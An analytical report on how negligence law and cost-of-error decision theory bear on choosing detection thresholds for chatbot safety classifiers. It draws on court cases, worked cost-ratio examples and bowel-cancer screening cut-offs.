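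The court considered the price of the glaucoma test but not the consequences of its errors. Jacobson and Kanna (2001), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis in the Courts*, report the criticism that the test has a high false-positive rate and that early detection does not always change the outcome. They add that the profession had in effect already weighed costs against benefits when it set the testing age at 40. Peizer's 1975 law review note, *Physicians and Surgeons*, reports specialists' objections that the instrument could scratch the cornea and that raised pressure does not always mean glaucoma. *Rationale for the USPSTF Recommendation on Screening for Glaucoma* (2005) explains that some people with glaucoma have normal pressure, so the test also misses cases.

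An invented example shows how much false alarms could matter. Suppose doctors test 25,000 patients under 40. The test finds the one patient with glaucoma but wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so about 1,250 healthy people need further examination. If losing one's sight is a $1 million loss, P × L is $40 per patient, and a $5 test looks like an obvious precaution. If each false alarm costs $300, false alarms add $15 per patient, and the total of $20 is still less than $40. If each costs $1,000, they add $50, and the total of $55 exceeds $40. The court did not attempt a full calculation, though one might have supported its ruling.

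Justice Utter came closer in a concurring opinion, where he mentioned that a high reading requires other tests to confirm or rule out glaucoma, though he did not count their cost. He also thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call doctors careless for following their profession's practice. In his view, the court was in effect imposing something close to strict liability, under which a defendant pays for an injury without being at fault. Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for every classifier miss that led to an injury, whatever threshold it had chosen and however good its reasons.

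Peizer worried that after the ruling doctors might feel obliged to give everyone blood counts, urine tests and electrocardiograms, which are also simple, cheap and safe. He also contrasted the one-in-25,000 risk with a Wisconsin case in which a 1% risk of a bad drug reaction had been too remote for liability. This second argument is weaker, because under the Hand formula a tiny risk can justify a cheap enough precaution.

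Later medical evidence partly supports the critics. UNLV's *Beyond Custom*, a page from a law school casebook, reproduces a passage on the findings of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel on screening. The panel found good evidence that early treatment slows the loss of visual field, but also that treatment can irritate the eyes and raise the risk of cataracts. It could not tell whether screening adults did more good than harm. These findings differ greatly from the court's description of a harmless test, but they do not show that testing Helling would have been a mistake. Jacobson and Kanna note that her doctors had ignored repeated complaints, which may have been negligent even by the profession's own standard.

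Helling sued over a missed diagnosis, and no one in court represented the healthy patients whom wider testing would have alarmed. Lawsuits over missed detections generally have this bias. The plaintiff is someone whose case the classifier missed, and the people a lower threshold would flag by mistake have no representative in court. A company that wants the jury to consider those people has to present the evidence itself.

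### What later law did with *Helling*

Washington's legislature responded to *Helling* in 1975 with *RCW 4.24.290*, which requires a patient to prove that the doctor failed to exercise the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession. Peizer took the statute as an attempt to nullify *Helling*, and Jacobson and Kanna describe the case as superseded. But in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), the Washington Supreme Court held that what it called the "limited" rule in *Helling* had survived. The majority noted that the original bill had said "practiced" rather than "possessed", and reasoned that doctors may possess the skill to give a test that they do not customarily give. Two justices dissented, citing a committee report that gave the bill's purpose as restoring the old standard. In *Harris v. Groth*, the court read a second statute as requiring reasonable prudence of doctors and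 treated custom as only some evidence of it. It added that plaintiffs would normally need expert testimony, which makes a ruling like *Helling* unlikely to recur often.

*Gates* is the closer analogy for a tiered system. Elisabeth Gates was 54 and severely short-sighted, which doubled her risk of glaucoma, and her first pressure reading was borderline. Her doctor looked at her optic nerves without dilating her pupils, saw nothing wrong and did no further tests, although two were inexpensive and safe. The Washington Supreme Court held that a jury could find him negligent for omitting them, but it required such tests only where earlier results were inconclusive or there was some other warning sign. A company whose classifier gives a conversation a middling score is in a similar position if it could run a second, more accurate model at little expense. Running the second model only on borderline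 cases costs far less than running it on every conversation, and it produces fewer false alarms than lowering the threshold for the final response.

According to Jacobson and Kanna, most courts that considered *Helling* rejected it and kept custom as the standard in medicine. This should not reassure AI companies much, since those courts were preserving a special rule for doctors. *The T.J. Hooper* applies to software developers unless courts extend that special rule to them.

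Peizer also thought it risky for judges to turn reasonable care into a fixed rule. In 1927 the US Supreme Court held that a driver at a railway crossing must stop, look and listen, and if necessary get out of the car. Seven years later it backed away from that rule because getting out can be useless or even dangerous. A court that ordered every classifier to act at a score of 0.5 would soon run into a similar problem, since the same score can mean very different things in two models.

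### Statutes and technical standards

Sometimes a statute settles the question of breach. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a defendant who violates a safety statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the plaintiff. In Choi's example from traffic law, a driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian cannot argue that running the light was reasonable. Some states treat the violation only as evidence of negligence.

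New York's companion law fits this doctrine in part. A bereaved family could rely on a company's failure to show the required crisis notice, but the duty to make "reasonable efforts" at detection would be less useful to them. To prove a violation of that duty, the family would have to prove that the company's efforts were unreasonable, which would already show a lack of reasonable care without the doctrine. Under the Restatement, a company that complied with the law may still have been negligent if a reasonable person would have done more.

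Technical standards carry less weight than statutes. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys a fairly small set of reported cases involving technologies from railways to digital platforms. In those cases, complying with a standard almost never decided the outcome, and breaching one was rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Courts considered what the standard was supposed to prove, whether it covered the defendant and the risk in question, and whether it reflected what people knew at the time. Many of the disputes were about whether the standard would help jurors or mislead them. Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to serve mainly as evidence, such as a basis for expert testimony, because organisations are writing them before the field has settled engineering practices or much experience of accidents.

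A certificate showing that a classifier passed an industry benchmark would therefore help a company, but a plaintiff could reply that the company ran the classifier at a different threshold or on different traffic. Existing standards may not address the threshold at all. Choi points out that NIST, the US standards agency, leaves the choice of metrics and threshold values to "human judgment" in its AI Risk Management Framework and acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure risk.

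### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect other people

The law does not generally require anyone to stop a third person from doing harm, but it makes exceptions for some relationships. The California Supreme Court created one in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he meant to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could readily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request, then released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

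The court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a potential victim once they determine that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, or should have determined it under the standards of their profession. The defendants objected that therapists cannot predict violence reliably and would issue many needless warnings. Unlike the court in *Helling*, this one considered the false alarms, and it concluded that the lives that might be saved justified unnecessary warnings. It also said that a reasonable professional judgment is not negligent merely because it turns out to be wrong.

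Justice Mosk agreed with the result because this psychologist had in fact predicted violence, but he would have dropped the words "should have determined" because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for predicting it. Justice Clark dissented, arguing that fear of disclosure would keep people out of treatment and that therapists would commit more patients who were not dangerous. In 1985 California's legislature narrowed therapists' liability to cases where the patient had communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

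Courts have not settled whether running a chatbot creates a duty comparable to a therapist's, though pending lawsuits may test this. If it does, Mosk's distinction would matter. A company whose reviewers read a credible threat and did nothing resembles the psychologist. If the classifier scored the threat just below the threshold and no person saw it, the plaintiff would have to argue that the company should have known, and classifiers have no established professional standard for judging that.

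### Data security and the meaning of "reasonable"

Companies that hold personal data have long faced a similar problem, because many laws require "reasonable" security without defining it. LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, exposed the personal details of about 9,300 people after an employee installed a file-sharing program on a work computer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered it to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out the order because it was too vague to enforce through penalties or findings of contempt. The court reasoned that if the FTC later accused LabMD of omitting some safeguard, the two sides' experts would disagree about whether reasonableness required it, and a judge could not settle the dispute from the order.

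Duties of reasonable care can still be enforceable after the ruling. The court assumed, without deciding, that careless data security could be an unfair practice, and objected to the wording of the order. An order directs a company's future conduct, unlike an award of damages, which rests on a jury's judgment of past conduct. A regulator that wants an enforceable order about a classifier would therefore do better to specify an action, such as reviewing the threshold every six months or keeping recall above 85% on a named set of test cases.

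The Sedona Conference, a nonprofit legal research group, tried to make reasonableness measurable in its *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021). It adapts the Hand formula to compare a company's existing safeguards (1) with an alternative that the company could have adopted (2). The existing safeguards are unreasonable if

B2 − B1 < (P × H)1 − (P × H)2

where B is the burden of the safeguards, P the probability of harm and H its magnitude. Suppose that encrypting its laptops would cost a company an extra $50,000 a year and reduce its expected annual harm from $200,000 to $80,000. The extra burden is less than the $120,000 of harm avoided, so the company should encrypt them.

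Hand's version is easiest to apply when a precaution removes the whole risk. The Sedona version counts only the reduction in risk, which suits classifiers better because lowering the threshold catches only some of the missed cases. The burden should include the extra false alarms and the harm they do to affected users. Decision theory can be used to derive a threshold from the same comparison once someone has assigned values to missed cases and false alarms. The Sedona test is a proposal and does not bind courts, but a company could use it to explain why it rejected an alternative.

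### Benchmarks for AI

Some scholars would judge an AI system by its results. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, argues that human performance alone is too low a bar for tasks at which AI should do better, and that there are often too few comparable algorithms to set a benchmark. He would therefore consider an algorithm negligent if it caused injury more often than the average for all humans and AI systems engaged in the same activity.

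Suppose that human drivers cover 900 million miles with two accidents per million, and automated cars cover 100 million miles with one per million. The benchmark is the combined rate, 1.9 accidents per million miles. A new automated system with a rate of 1.95 would be negligent, although it is slightly safer than human drivers. If automated cars came to drive half the miles at the same accident rates, the benchmark would fall to 1.5. Diamantis counts this tightening as an advantage, along with the incentive for firms to release only algorithms that make people safer overall.

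The proposal suits driving better than detection. Drivers all do roughly the same thing, and people can count crashes per mile. No human workforce reads a million chatbot conversations a week, so it is unclear whose misses would go into the average. If the benchmark counted only injuries that followed a miss, a classifier could beat it by flagging everyone. The comparison would need a second rate for injuries caused by false alarms, such as harm from a police visit. Even then, a company with a better-than-average record might have skipped a cheap precaution, and courts have traditionally treated that as negligence.

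Choi suggests that the customary standard used for doctors and lawyers might suit AI developers, because their practices are still changing and experts disagree. It would make developers explain their customs in court and still hold them liable for obviously unacceptable practices. However, if most companies set their thresholds too high, a customary standard would protect all of them, which is the problem Hand identified in *The T.J. Hooper*.

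A more basic objection to balancing tests is that reasonable care is not only a matter of costs and benefits. Jacobson and Kanna observe that although the Hand formula dominates legal writing on negligence, judges still generally tell jurors to consider what a reasonable person would have done in similar circumstances. They find it unclear whether the formula sets the standard at trial or mainly helps appeals judges review the outcome. Critics also argue that when a company saves money by leaving its users at risk, it keeps the savings while the users bear the danger, so it seems wrong to treat a dollar of its profit as equal to a dollar of their injury. On this view, people are entitled to some level of safety even when it costs more than the harm it is expected to prevent. The court in *Helling* reasoned similarly about its one patient in 25,000.

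The moral objection is strong when a company refuses to pay for a better model or more reviewers, but weaker when it declines to lower its threshold, because other users would bear much of the harm from a lower threshold. Someone who loses an account or gets a visit from the police because of a false alarm has not profited from the chatbot either, and has as good a claim to reasonable care as the person the classifier missed.

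## Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

A company can use Hand's comparison of burden and expected loss to choose a threshold before any lawsuit. To do so, it must first set the cost ratio R, which is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm for a given response.

### The rule for a single conversation

Suppose that a classifier gives a conversation a probability p of being harmful, and that its probabilities are well calibrated on the service's own traffic. Count a false alarm as a cost of 1, so that a miss costs R. If the company acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is 1 − p. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × R. Acting is at least as good as doing nothing when

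1 − p ≤ p × R

which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 / (1 + R)

If missing a harmful conversation is four times as bad as a false alarm (R = 4), the company should act on any conversation with at least a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is 99 times as bad (R = 99), the company should act at 1%. The default threshold of 50% is right only when the two errors are equally bad (R = 1). A developer who uses it for a crisis notice is therefore treating failure to show the notice to a suicidal user as no worse than showing it to someone who doesn't need it.

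The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the medical form of this rule in the 1970s, for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited*, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. B/H is the cost ratio, because a patient whose disease is missed loses the benefit of treatment.

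*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gave the rule for machine-learning classifiers. Under this rule, it can be sensible to act as if something is true when it is probably false. For example, a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also advises measuring every outcome from the same baseline, the situation before the decision. A police visit can frighten or injure a person who really is suicidal, so a company that enters a cost of zero for every correct referral will overestimate R.

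The formula works only with true probabilities. If a classifier is poorly calibrated, Elkan advises finding by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safety classifiers in Southeast Asian languages, found that two widely used guard models had their highest F1 score (a single number that combines precision and recall) at a threshold of about 0.1, and that the score fell as the threshold rose towards the usual 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 may still be wrong for a crisis notice, because F1 does not take the cost ratio into account.

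### The same rule on the ROC curve

A developer who has measured recall and false-positive rates at several thresholds can apply the rule without trusting the scores as probabilities. With base rate b, the average cost per conversation is

b × (1 − recall) × R + (1 − b) × false-positive rate

Lowering the threshold slightly is worthwhile as long as b × R × (rise in recall) is larger than (1 − b) × (rise in false-positive rate). At the best point on a smooth curve the two are equal, which means that

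slope of the ROC curve = ((1 − b) / b) × (1 / R)

Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, derived this condition for doctors reading medical images. Their version also includes the costs of correct decisions, so the cost of a miss is the difference between the outcome of missing a disease and the outcome of finding it. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, concluded that when a disease is very rare, doctors must keep the false-positive rate small even if they then miss many cases.

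*The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, from the US National Academies, gives an example in which finding a slow-growing cancer early adds 0.5 years of life and a false positive takes away 0.05 years, because it can lead to risky surgery. R is therefore 10. If 10% of the population has the cancer, the best slope is 0.9, and the example's test should run at 80% sensitivity with a 17% false-positive rate. If only 1% has it, the best slope is 9.9, and the test should run at 42% sensitivity with a 1% false-positive rate. In both populations, doctors should act when the probability of cancer reaches 1/11, or about 9%, but it takes a more extreme test result to reach that probability when the cancer is rarer.

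Let R be how many times worse it is to miss a harmful conversation than to flag a harmless one. For the companion chatbot with 2,000 harmful conversations in a million, the best threshold is where the ROC curve has a slope of 499/R. A threshold of 0.5 implies that R = 1 only if the score is a true probability on live traffic. If the developer calibrated the score on a test set that was half harmful, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a slope of 1, which implies that R = 499.

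Some developers choose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) does so for guard models tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The index also peaks where the slope is 1, so using it on the example service would again imply that R = 499. The paper also gives an alternative threshold, the lowest score of any known harmful text. This catches every harmful text in the test set, however many harmless texts it flags, as if no number of false alarms could outweigh a miss.

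### Three settings compared

Most companies will choose from a handful of tested thresholds. Suppose the example service can choose between setting A, which has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and two alternatives. Setting B has a lower threshold, with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Setting C has a higher threshold, with 60% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. Each row below compares a setting with the one above it, and C with flagging nobody.

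| Setting | Detected | Missed | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra detection |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C | 1,200 | 800 | 998 | 0.8 |
| A | 1,600 | 400 | 9,980 | 22 |
| B | 1,900 | 100 | 49,900 | 133 |

Moving from C to A finds 400 more people at the price of 8,982 more false alarms, or about 22 each. Moving from A to B finds 300 more at the price of 39,920, or about 133 each. Of the three, C is therefore best if R is between 0.8 and 22, A if it is between 22 and 133, and B if it is higher. (Above about 9,500, it would be better still to show the notice to everyone.)

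B's overall average of 26 false alarms per detection is misleading because most of those detections were already available at A. Moving from A to B adds 300 detections, with far more than 50 false alarms for each, which is too many for someone who would accept up to 50 per detection.

This is the Hand formula applied at the margin. The burden of moving from A to B is 39,920 false alarms, and the expected loss it avoids is 300 misses. The company had a duty to move to B if 39,920 is less than 300 × R, or when R exceeds 133. If the company would also have to pay for more reviewers or computing, that cost is part of the burden.

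The result can depend on which alternative a plaintiff picks. The setting from the earlier negligence example, with 90% recall and a 3% false-positive rate, lies between A and B. Moving from A to that setting adds about 100 false alarms per extra detection, and moving from there to B adds about 200. If R is 150, B is better than A, so a plaintiff who proposed B could show that A was too lax, but the best choice would have been the setting in between. A company that wants to defend its threshold should therefore compare it with the nearest alternatives as well as distant ones.

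Whether R exceeds 133 depends on how the system responds to a flag. Many people would accept showing 133 people a crisis-line banner they do not need so that one more person with suicidal thoughts sees a helpline number. That judgment supports B, unless users see so many banners that they learn to ignore them.

A police referral is very different. At setting C, a company that called the police on every flag would send them each week to 1,200 people who had expressed suicidal thoughts and 998 who had not. That many wrong visits is hard to defend when visits can be dangerous and may not help even the people correctly flagged. Elkan shows that if an action benefits neither the people correctly flagged nor those wrongly flagged, the best policy is never to take it, whatever the classifier's score. If the visits do help the people correctly flagged, human review could change the balance. Reviewers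 who upheld every correct flag and rejected 95% of the false alarms would cut the wrong visits to about 50 a week. Even then, "expresses suicidal thoughts" is too broad a category for police referrals. The company should count a referral as correct only if the person is in immediate danger, which is true of far fewer people.

### When nobody agrees on the cost ratio

A company's doctors, lawyers and product managers may all have different values of R in mind. In 2006 Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for this situation in *Decision curve analysis*, which does not require anyone to settle on a single value. The analyst calculates the net benefit of each option over a range of plausible cost ratios:

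net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of cases and p is the threshold probability, so p/(1 − p) equals 1/R. False alarms are converted into an equivalent number of lost detections. Multiplying by n gives the weekly net benefit for the example service, in detections:

| Cost ratio | C | A | B | Flag everyone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1,100 | 602 | −3,090 | −97,800 |
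| 50 | 1,180 | 1,400 | 902 | −17,960 |
| 200 | 1,195 | 1,550 | 1,651 | −2,990 |

If the doctors think R is 90 and the product managers think it is 30, they don't need to agree, because A is the best of the three options at both values. They need to resolve the disagreement only if the best option changes somewhere between their estimates.

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, apply the method to 740 men with a raised PSA level, a possible sign of prostate cancer, of whom 192 had cancer. They estimate that men would want a biopsy once their risk reached between 10% and 40%. A 10% threshold treats a missed cancer as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, and a 40% threshold treats it as 1.5 times as bad. Throughout that range, using a statistical model to choose men for biopsy had a higher net benefit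 than biopsying all of them or none. They also warn against testing a model on the data used to build it, because even a model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients will typically seem to predict moderately well for those patients.

Another approach, called Neyman–Pearson classification, is to cap the miss rate and then minimize false alarms within that cap. The cap appeals to regulators because a limit such as "miss no more than 10%" is easy to write down, but it is harder to meet than it looks. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) shows that classifiers trained in the standard way to satisfy such a limit exceed it on average on new cases, because training fits them to chance patterns in the sample.

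The same thing happens with a simple threshold. Suppose that a developer has 100 labelled harmful conversations and sets the threshold so that exactly 10 of them fall below it. On new traffic, the miss rate will be above 10% more than half the time. Methods of risk control correct for this by leaving a margin. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe two versions. Conformal risk control keeps the miss rate under the cap on average, over all the samples the developer might have drawn. With n labelled harmful cases, of which the classifier misses k, it requires that

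(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ cap

In the example, this allows 9 misses in the sample. The stronger version keeps the miss rate under the cap with a stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a standard bound allows only 5 misses. With a cap of 1%, even a classifier that missed no harmful cases would need to be tested on at least 99 labelled harmful cases for the average guarantee and 230 for the stronger one.

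The margin and the cap both increase false alarms. When Schirmer and colleagues capped the misses of a monitor that looks for wrong answers in mathematics, tight caps produced high false-alarm rates. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) tested caps on guard models that answer only "block" or "allow". These models have no adjustable threshold, so they searched for a set of instructions that met the cap with 90% confidence. The task was to catch prompt injections, which are commands hidden in a text to hijack an AI system. On one dataset, a guard built on GPT-4o mini let through 58% of harmless texts under a 10% cap and 86% under a 30% cap. Every certified guard stayed within its cap on new test data.

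These guarantees hold only while new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jawad and colleagues warn that a change in the users or in the mix of attacks can invalidate the certificate, and that it does not cover attackers who adapt to the guard. The language of people in distress also changes, and a new slang term for suicide could raise the miss rate without the certificate reflecting the increase.

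A cap also implies a cost ratio. On the example service, a 10% cap leads to the setting with 90% recall and a 3% false-positive rate, which is the best option only if R is between about 100 and 200. A regulator who thinks 10% is a reasonable cap for every response would be assuming that range for both police referrals and banners.

A cap must also apply to the right error rate. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) uses the false omission rate, the share of unflagged cases that are harmful. This rate is 0.04% at setting A, but it would be only 0.2% for a classifier that flagged nobody. A 1% cap would therefore permit a company to detect nothing on a service where harm is this rare.

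Finally, a company can set the threshold by the number of flags its reviewers can handle. At five minutes a flag, weekly review would take 965 hours at setting A, 4,317 at B and about 183 at C. Five full-time reviewers could manage C. Methods that cap false alarms help with this planning. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied one to phishing detection. The method reduced Claude Sonnet 4's false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, but also lowered its recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. With another model, it saved 25 unnecessary reviews per 10,000 emails when one email in 50 was phishing.

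Capacity is the weakest of the three justifications, because the company decides how many reviewers to employ. Moving from C to A takes about two extra hours of review per extra detection, and moving from A to B takes about eleven. A plaintiff could calculate the wages for those hours and ask why the company would not pay them. A fixed capacity also makes the threshold depend on other people's conversations. In a week when many users are in distress, a person whose score would normally lead to a review might not get one.

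### Several thresholds in one system

Since the cost ratio belongs to the response, a system with several responses needs several thresholds. The developer can treat each response as an addition to the milder ones and compare its extra cost to a harmless user with its extra benefit to a user in danger. The values below are invented, in units of one unneeded notice:

| Response added | Cost to a harmless user | Benefit to a user in danger | Cost ratio | Minimum probability |
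|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Crisis notice | 1 | 200 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Human review | 20 | 400 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Pausing the chat before review | 300 | 300 | 1 | 50% |

A conversation with a 10% chance of being harmful would lead to a notice and a review, but the chat would continue. Human review has the largest benefit in the table but needs a higher threshold than the notice because it exposes a private conversation. *Preparing for the bedside*, a study of a model that predicts postpartum depression, uses similar reasoning to set a threshold below 0.5, on the assumption that follow-up does minimal harm.

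Medicine has a close parallel to the middle tier. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for a doctor who can order a further test. The doctor should leave the patient untreated below the lower threshold, order the test between the two, and treat at once above the upper one. Both thresholds depend on how reliable and risky the test is, as well as on the treatment. By the same logic, the middle band should be wider when reviewers are better, and narrower when they are slow, since a person in danger may come to harm while waiting.

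A middle band also allows a cap on both kinds of error at once. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) describes a classifier that can leave cases undecided. On data about criminal defendants, an ordinary Neyman–Pearson classifier kept one error rate under 25% but put no limit on the other. With high probability, the new method kept both under 25% among the cases it decided. Reviewers then have to handle the undecided cases.

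Adding tiers does not always help much. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compares a single filter on users' prompts with a two-stage system that also checks some of the chatbot's answers. When both systems refused the same share of harmless requests, the second stage brought only a small gain, which did not appear consistently on new data. However, both stages led to the same response, blocking the answer. The argument for tiers is stronger when they lead to very different responses, such as a banner and a police visit.

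### Objections to weighing costs

Adding up the harm from errors treats annoyance to many people as equal to danger to one, although the many get nothing in return. There is a good justification for this when the response is mild, because few users can be sure they will never be the person in danger, so someone choosing the threshold in advance might gladly accept some false alarms. At setting B, a user with one harmless conversation a week would see an unneeded banner two or three times a year. The justification is weaker if the same people trigger the classifier repeatedly, as a crime novelist might, and it fails for responses that can ruin someone's life. For those responses, a company can set a firm limit, such as no police referral without human review, and weigh harms only within that limit.

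Many people also object to putting a price on a life. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of radiotherapy for breast cancer, says that the gains and losses from medical decisions are usually unknown and impossible to measure. Metz and colleagues had already answered that doctors make these value judgments in their daily decisions, and called assigning the values "an inescapable responsibility of the physician, the patient, and society". A company that has all three settings available and runs at A is likewise acting as if R lies between 22 and 133, even if nobody there has discussed it. It cannot avoid making a judgment, though that judgment may be wrong. The formula requires only a ratio, so the company can ask how many unneeded banners it would accept for one more referral without giving a life a dollar value.

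R should include only the harm that detection prevents, so a company that assumes every detection prevents a tragedy will overestimate it. Djulbegovic and colleagues make a similar correction by including the effectiveness of treatment in their threshold. Suppose that the harm facing an undetected user is, on average, 10,000 times as bad as an unneeded notice. If the notice prevents 2% of that harm, R is 200 and B is the best of the three settings. If it prevents 1%, R is 100 and A is best. If it prevents 0.1%, R is 10 and C is best. A company that does not know whether its crisis notice works therefore cannot be confident about its threshold, however well it has measured the classifier. It might do more good by improving the notice than by adjusting the threshold.

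Simple sums of costs also overstate the total when the risks are large because, as Metz and colleagues caution, a person can die only once. Similarly, if one user has five harmful conversations in a week and the classifier catches the first, missing the second does much less damage than missing the user altogether. For responses aimed at the person, the company should therefore calculate recall per user.

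The calculation also uses average error rates, which can hide large differences between groups, as Jawad and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. Suppose that speakers of a minority dialect produce a tenth of the example service's traffic, harmful and harmless alike, and that the classifier has 60% recall and a 3% false-positive rate for them. If it had about 82% recall and a 0.8% false-positive rate for everyone else, the totals would match those of setting A. Yet speakers of the dialect would be more than twice as likely as other users to go undetected when in danger, and nearly four times as likely to trigger a false alarm.

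Lowering the threshold for that group would reduce misses but add false alarms, and raising it would do the reverse. Only a classifier that is more accurate on the dialect can reduce both. The company can still calculate the marginal trade-off separately for each group to check whether a threshold that looks reasonable overall is a poor one for some users.

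## Cut-offs in medical screening and suicide-risk prediction

Health services have set cut-offs for rare conditions for decades, and they often publish the figures and their reasons. Bowel cancer screening is unusually well documented, because the test produces a number, health economists have modelled tens of thousands of ways to use it, and England began lowering its cut-off in 2026. Suicide-risk prediction is closer in subject to what a chatbot company has to do, but its record is much poorer.

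### Judging a test together with its treatment

The best-known criteria for deciding whether to screen for a disease are the ten that Wilson and Jungner wrote for the World Health Organization in 1968. Few concern the test itself, which must be suitable and acceptable to the public, and none sets a minimum accuracy. Others require that doctors understand how the disease develops, that an accepted treatment exists, and that facilities are available to diagnose and treat people who test positive. A positive result helps a patient only through the care that follows, so a mediocre test for a treatable disease can help patients more than an excellent test for an untreatable one.

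Doctors may also use the same test at very different cut-offs. The faecal immunochemical test (FIT) measures traces of blood in a stool sample, in micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of faeces (µg/g). *Model Health and Resource Consequences of Reducing the Faecal Immunochemical Test (FIT)* (Whyte and Sun, 2025) reports that British guidance tells doctors to refer adults with suspicious symptoms at 10 µg/g or more, while England's screening programme for people without symptoms has used 120 µg/g. Cancer is more common among people with symptoms, so a much lower result justifies the same examination.

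### Bowel cancer at four cut-offs

In England, people aged 50 to 74 receive a FIT kit by post every two years. If the result reaches the cut-off, the programme offers further tests, usually a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel and can remove polyps before they turn into cancer.

The English evidence on how many cancers different cut-offs would find comes from a 2014 pilot study. *Faecal immunochemical testing in bowel cancer screening* (Li, Sharples and colleagues, 2020) analysed the results of 27,238 people who completed a test. The pilot referred everyone at 20 µg/g or above, so the researchers could count how many cancers a higher cut-off would have missed. The last column of the table below compares each row with the one above it, and the first row with referring nobody.

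| Cut-off (µg/g) | People referred | Cancers found | Recall for cancer | Recall for high-risk polyps | Extra referrals per extra cancer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 120 | 576 (2.1%) | 43 | 48% | 25% | 13 |
| 80 | 802 (2.9%) | 53 | 59% | 32% | 23 |
| 40 | 1,421 (5.2%) | 66 | 73% | 50% | 48 |
| 20 | 2,133 (7.8%) | 74 | 82% | 64% | 89 |

At England's cut-off of 120, the test missed about half of the cancers. Lowering the cut-off finds more, but each reduction requires more referrals per extra cancer found than the one before. The same pattern appeared with settings C, A and B on the example chatbot service.

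The recall figures depend partly on an estimate. Nobody with a reading below 20 had a colonoscopy, so Li and colleagues extrapolated from higher readings and concluded that about 16 more cancers had gone undetected. If the true number were 40, recall at a cut-off of 20 would be 65%. A chatbot company that labels only flagged conversations also has to estimate how many cases its classifier missed.

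The trade-off also depends on what counts as a success. If high-risk polyps count along with cancers, lowering the cut-off from 40 to 20 takes about 13 extra referrals per finding instead of 89. In the programme's 2023 data, which Whyte and Sun analysed, 9.7% of the people with a recorded follow-up result had cancer, a lower precision than setting A's 14%. But another 11.5% had large or high-risk polyps, and only about 10% had a completely normal result. Many people who would be false alarms if only cancers counted therefore had something a doctor would want to know about.

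### How colonoscopy capacity set the English figure

England did not choose its cut-off of 120 as the best balance between missed cancers and unnecessary colonoscopies. *Optimizing the design of a repeated fecal immunochemical test bowel cancer screening* (Whyte, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) describes the modelling behind the decision, which simulated 60,221 screening programmes with different cut-offs, age ranges and intervals between tests. With no limit on colonoscopies, the most cost-effective programme was the most intensive one considered, a yearly test from age 50 to 74 with a cut-off of 20.

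The health service could manage only about 50,000 screening colonoscopies a year. Under that limit, the 20 most cost-effective programmes tested people every two years, started between the ages of 50 and 53, and had cut-offs between 127 and 166. With 90,000 colonoscopies, the best cut-offs fell to between 100 and 129. In the model, it was better to use scarce colonoscopies to screen a wider range of ages at a high cut-off than to screen fewer people at a low one. Whyte and colleagues therefore recommended that England lower the starting age first, and then the cut-off, as capacity grew.

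Under a proposal in the UK National Screening Committee's *Bowel cancer Screening* (2018), the programme would aim to test "at as low a threshold as possible", down to 20, but would have to begin at a "manageable threshold" and reduce it over time. England introduced the test in June 2019 with a cut-off of 120, for people aged 60 to 74. It finished extending screening down to age 50 in 2025.

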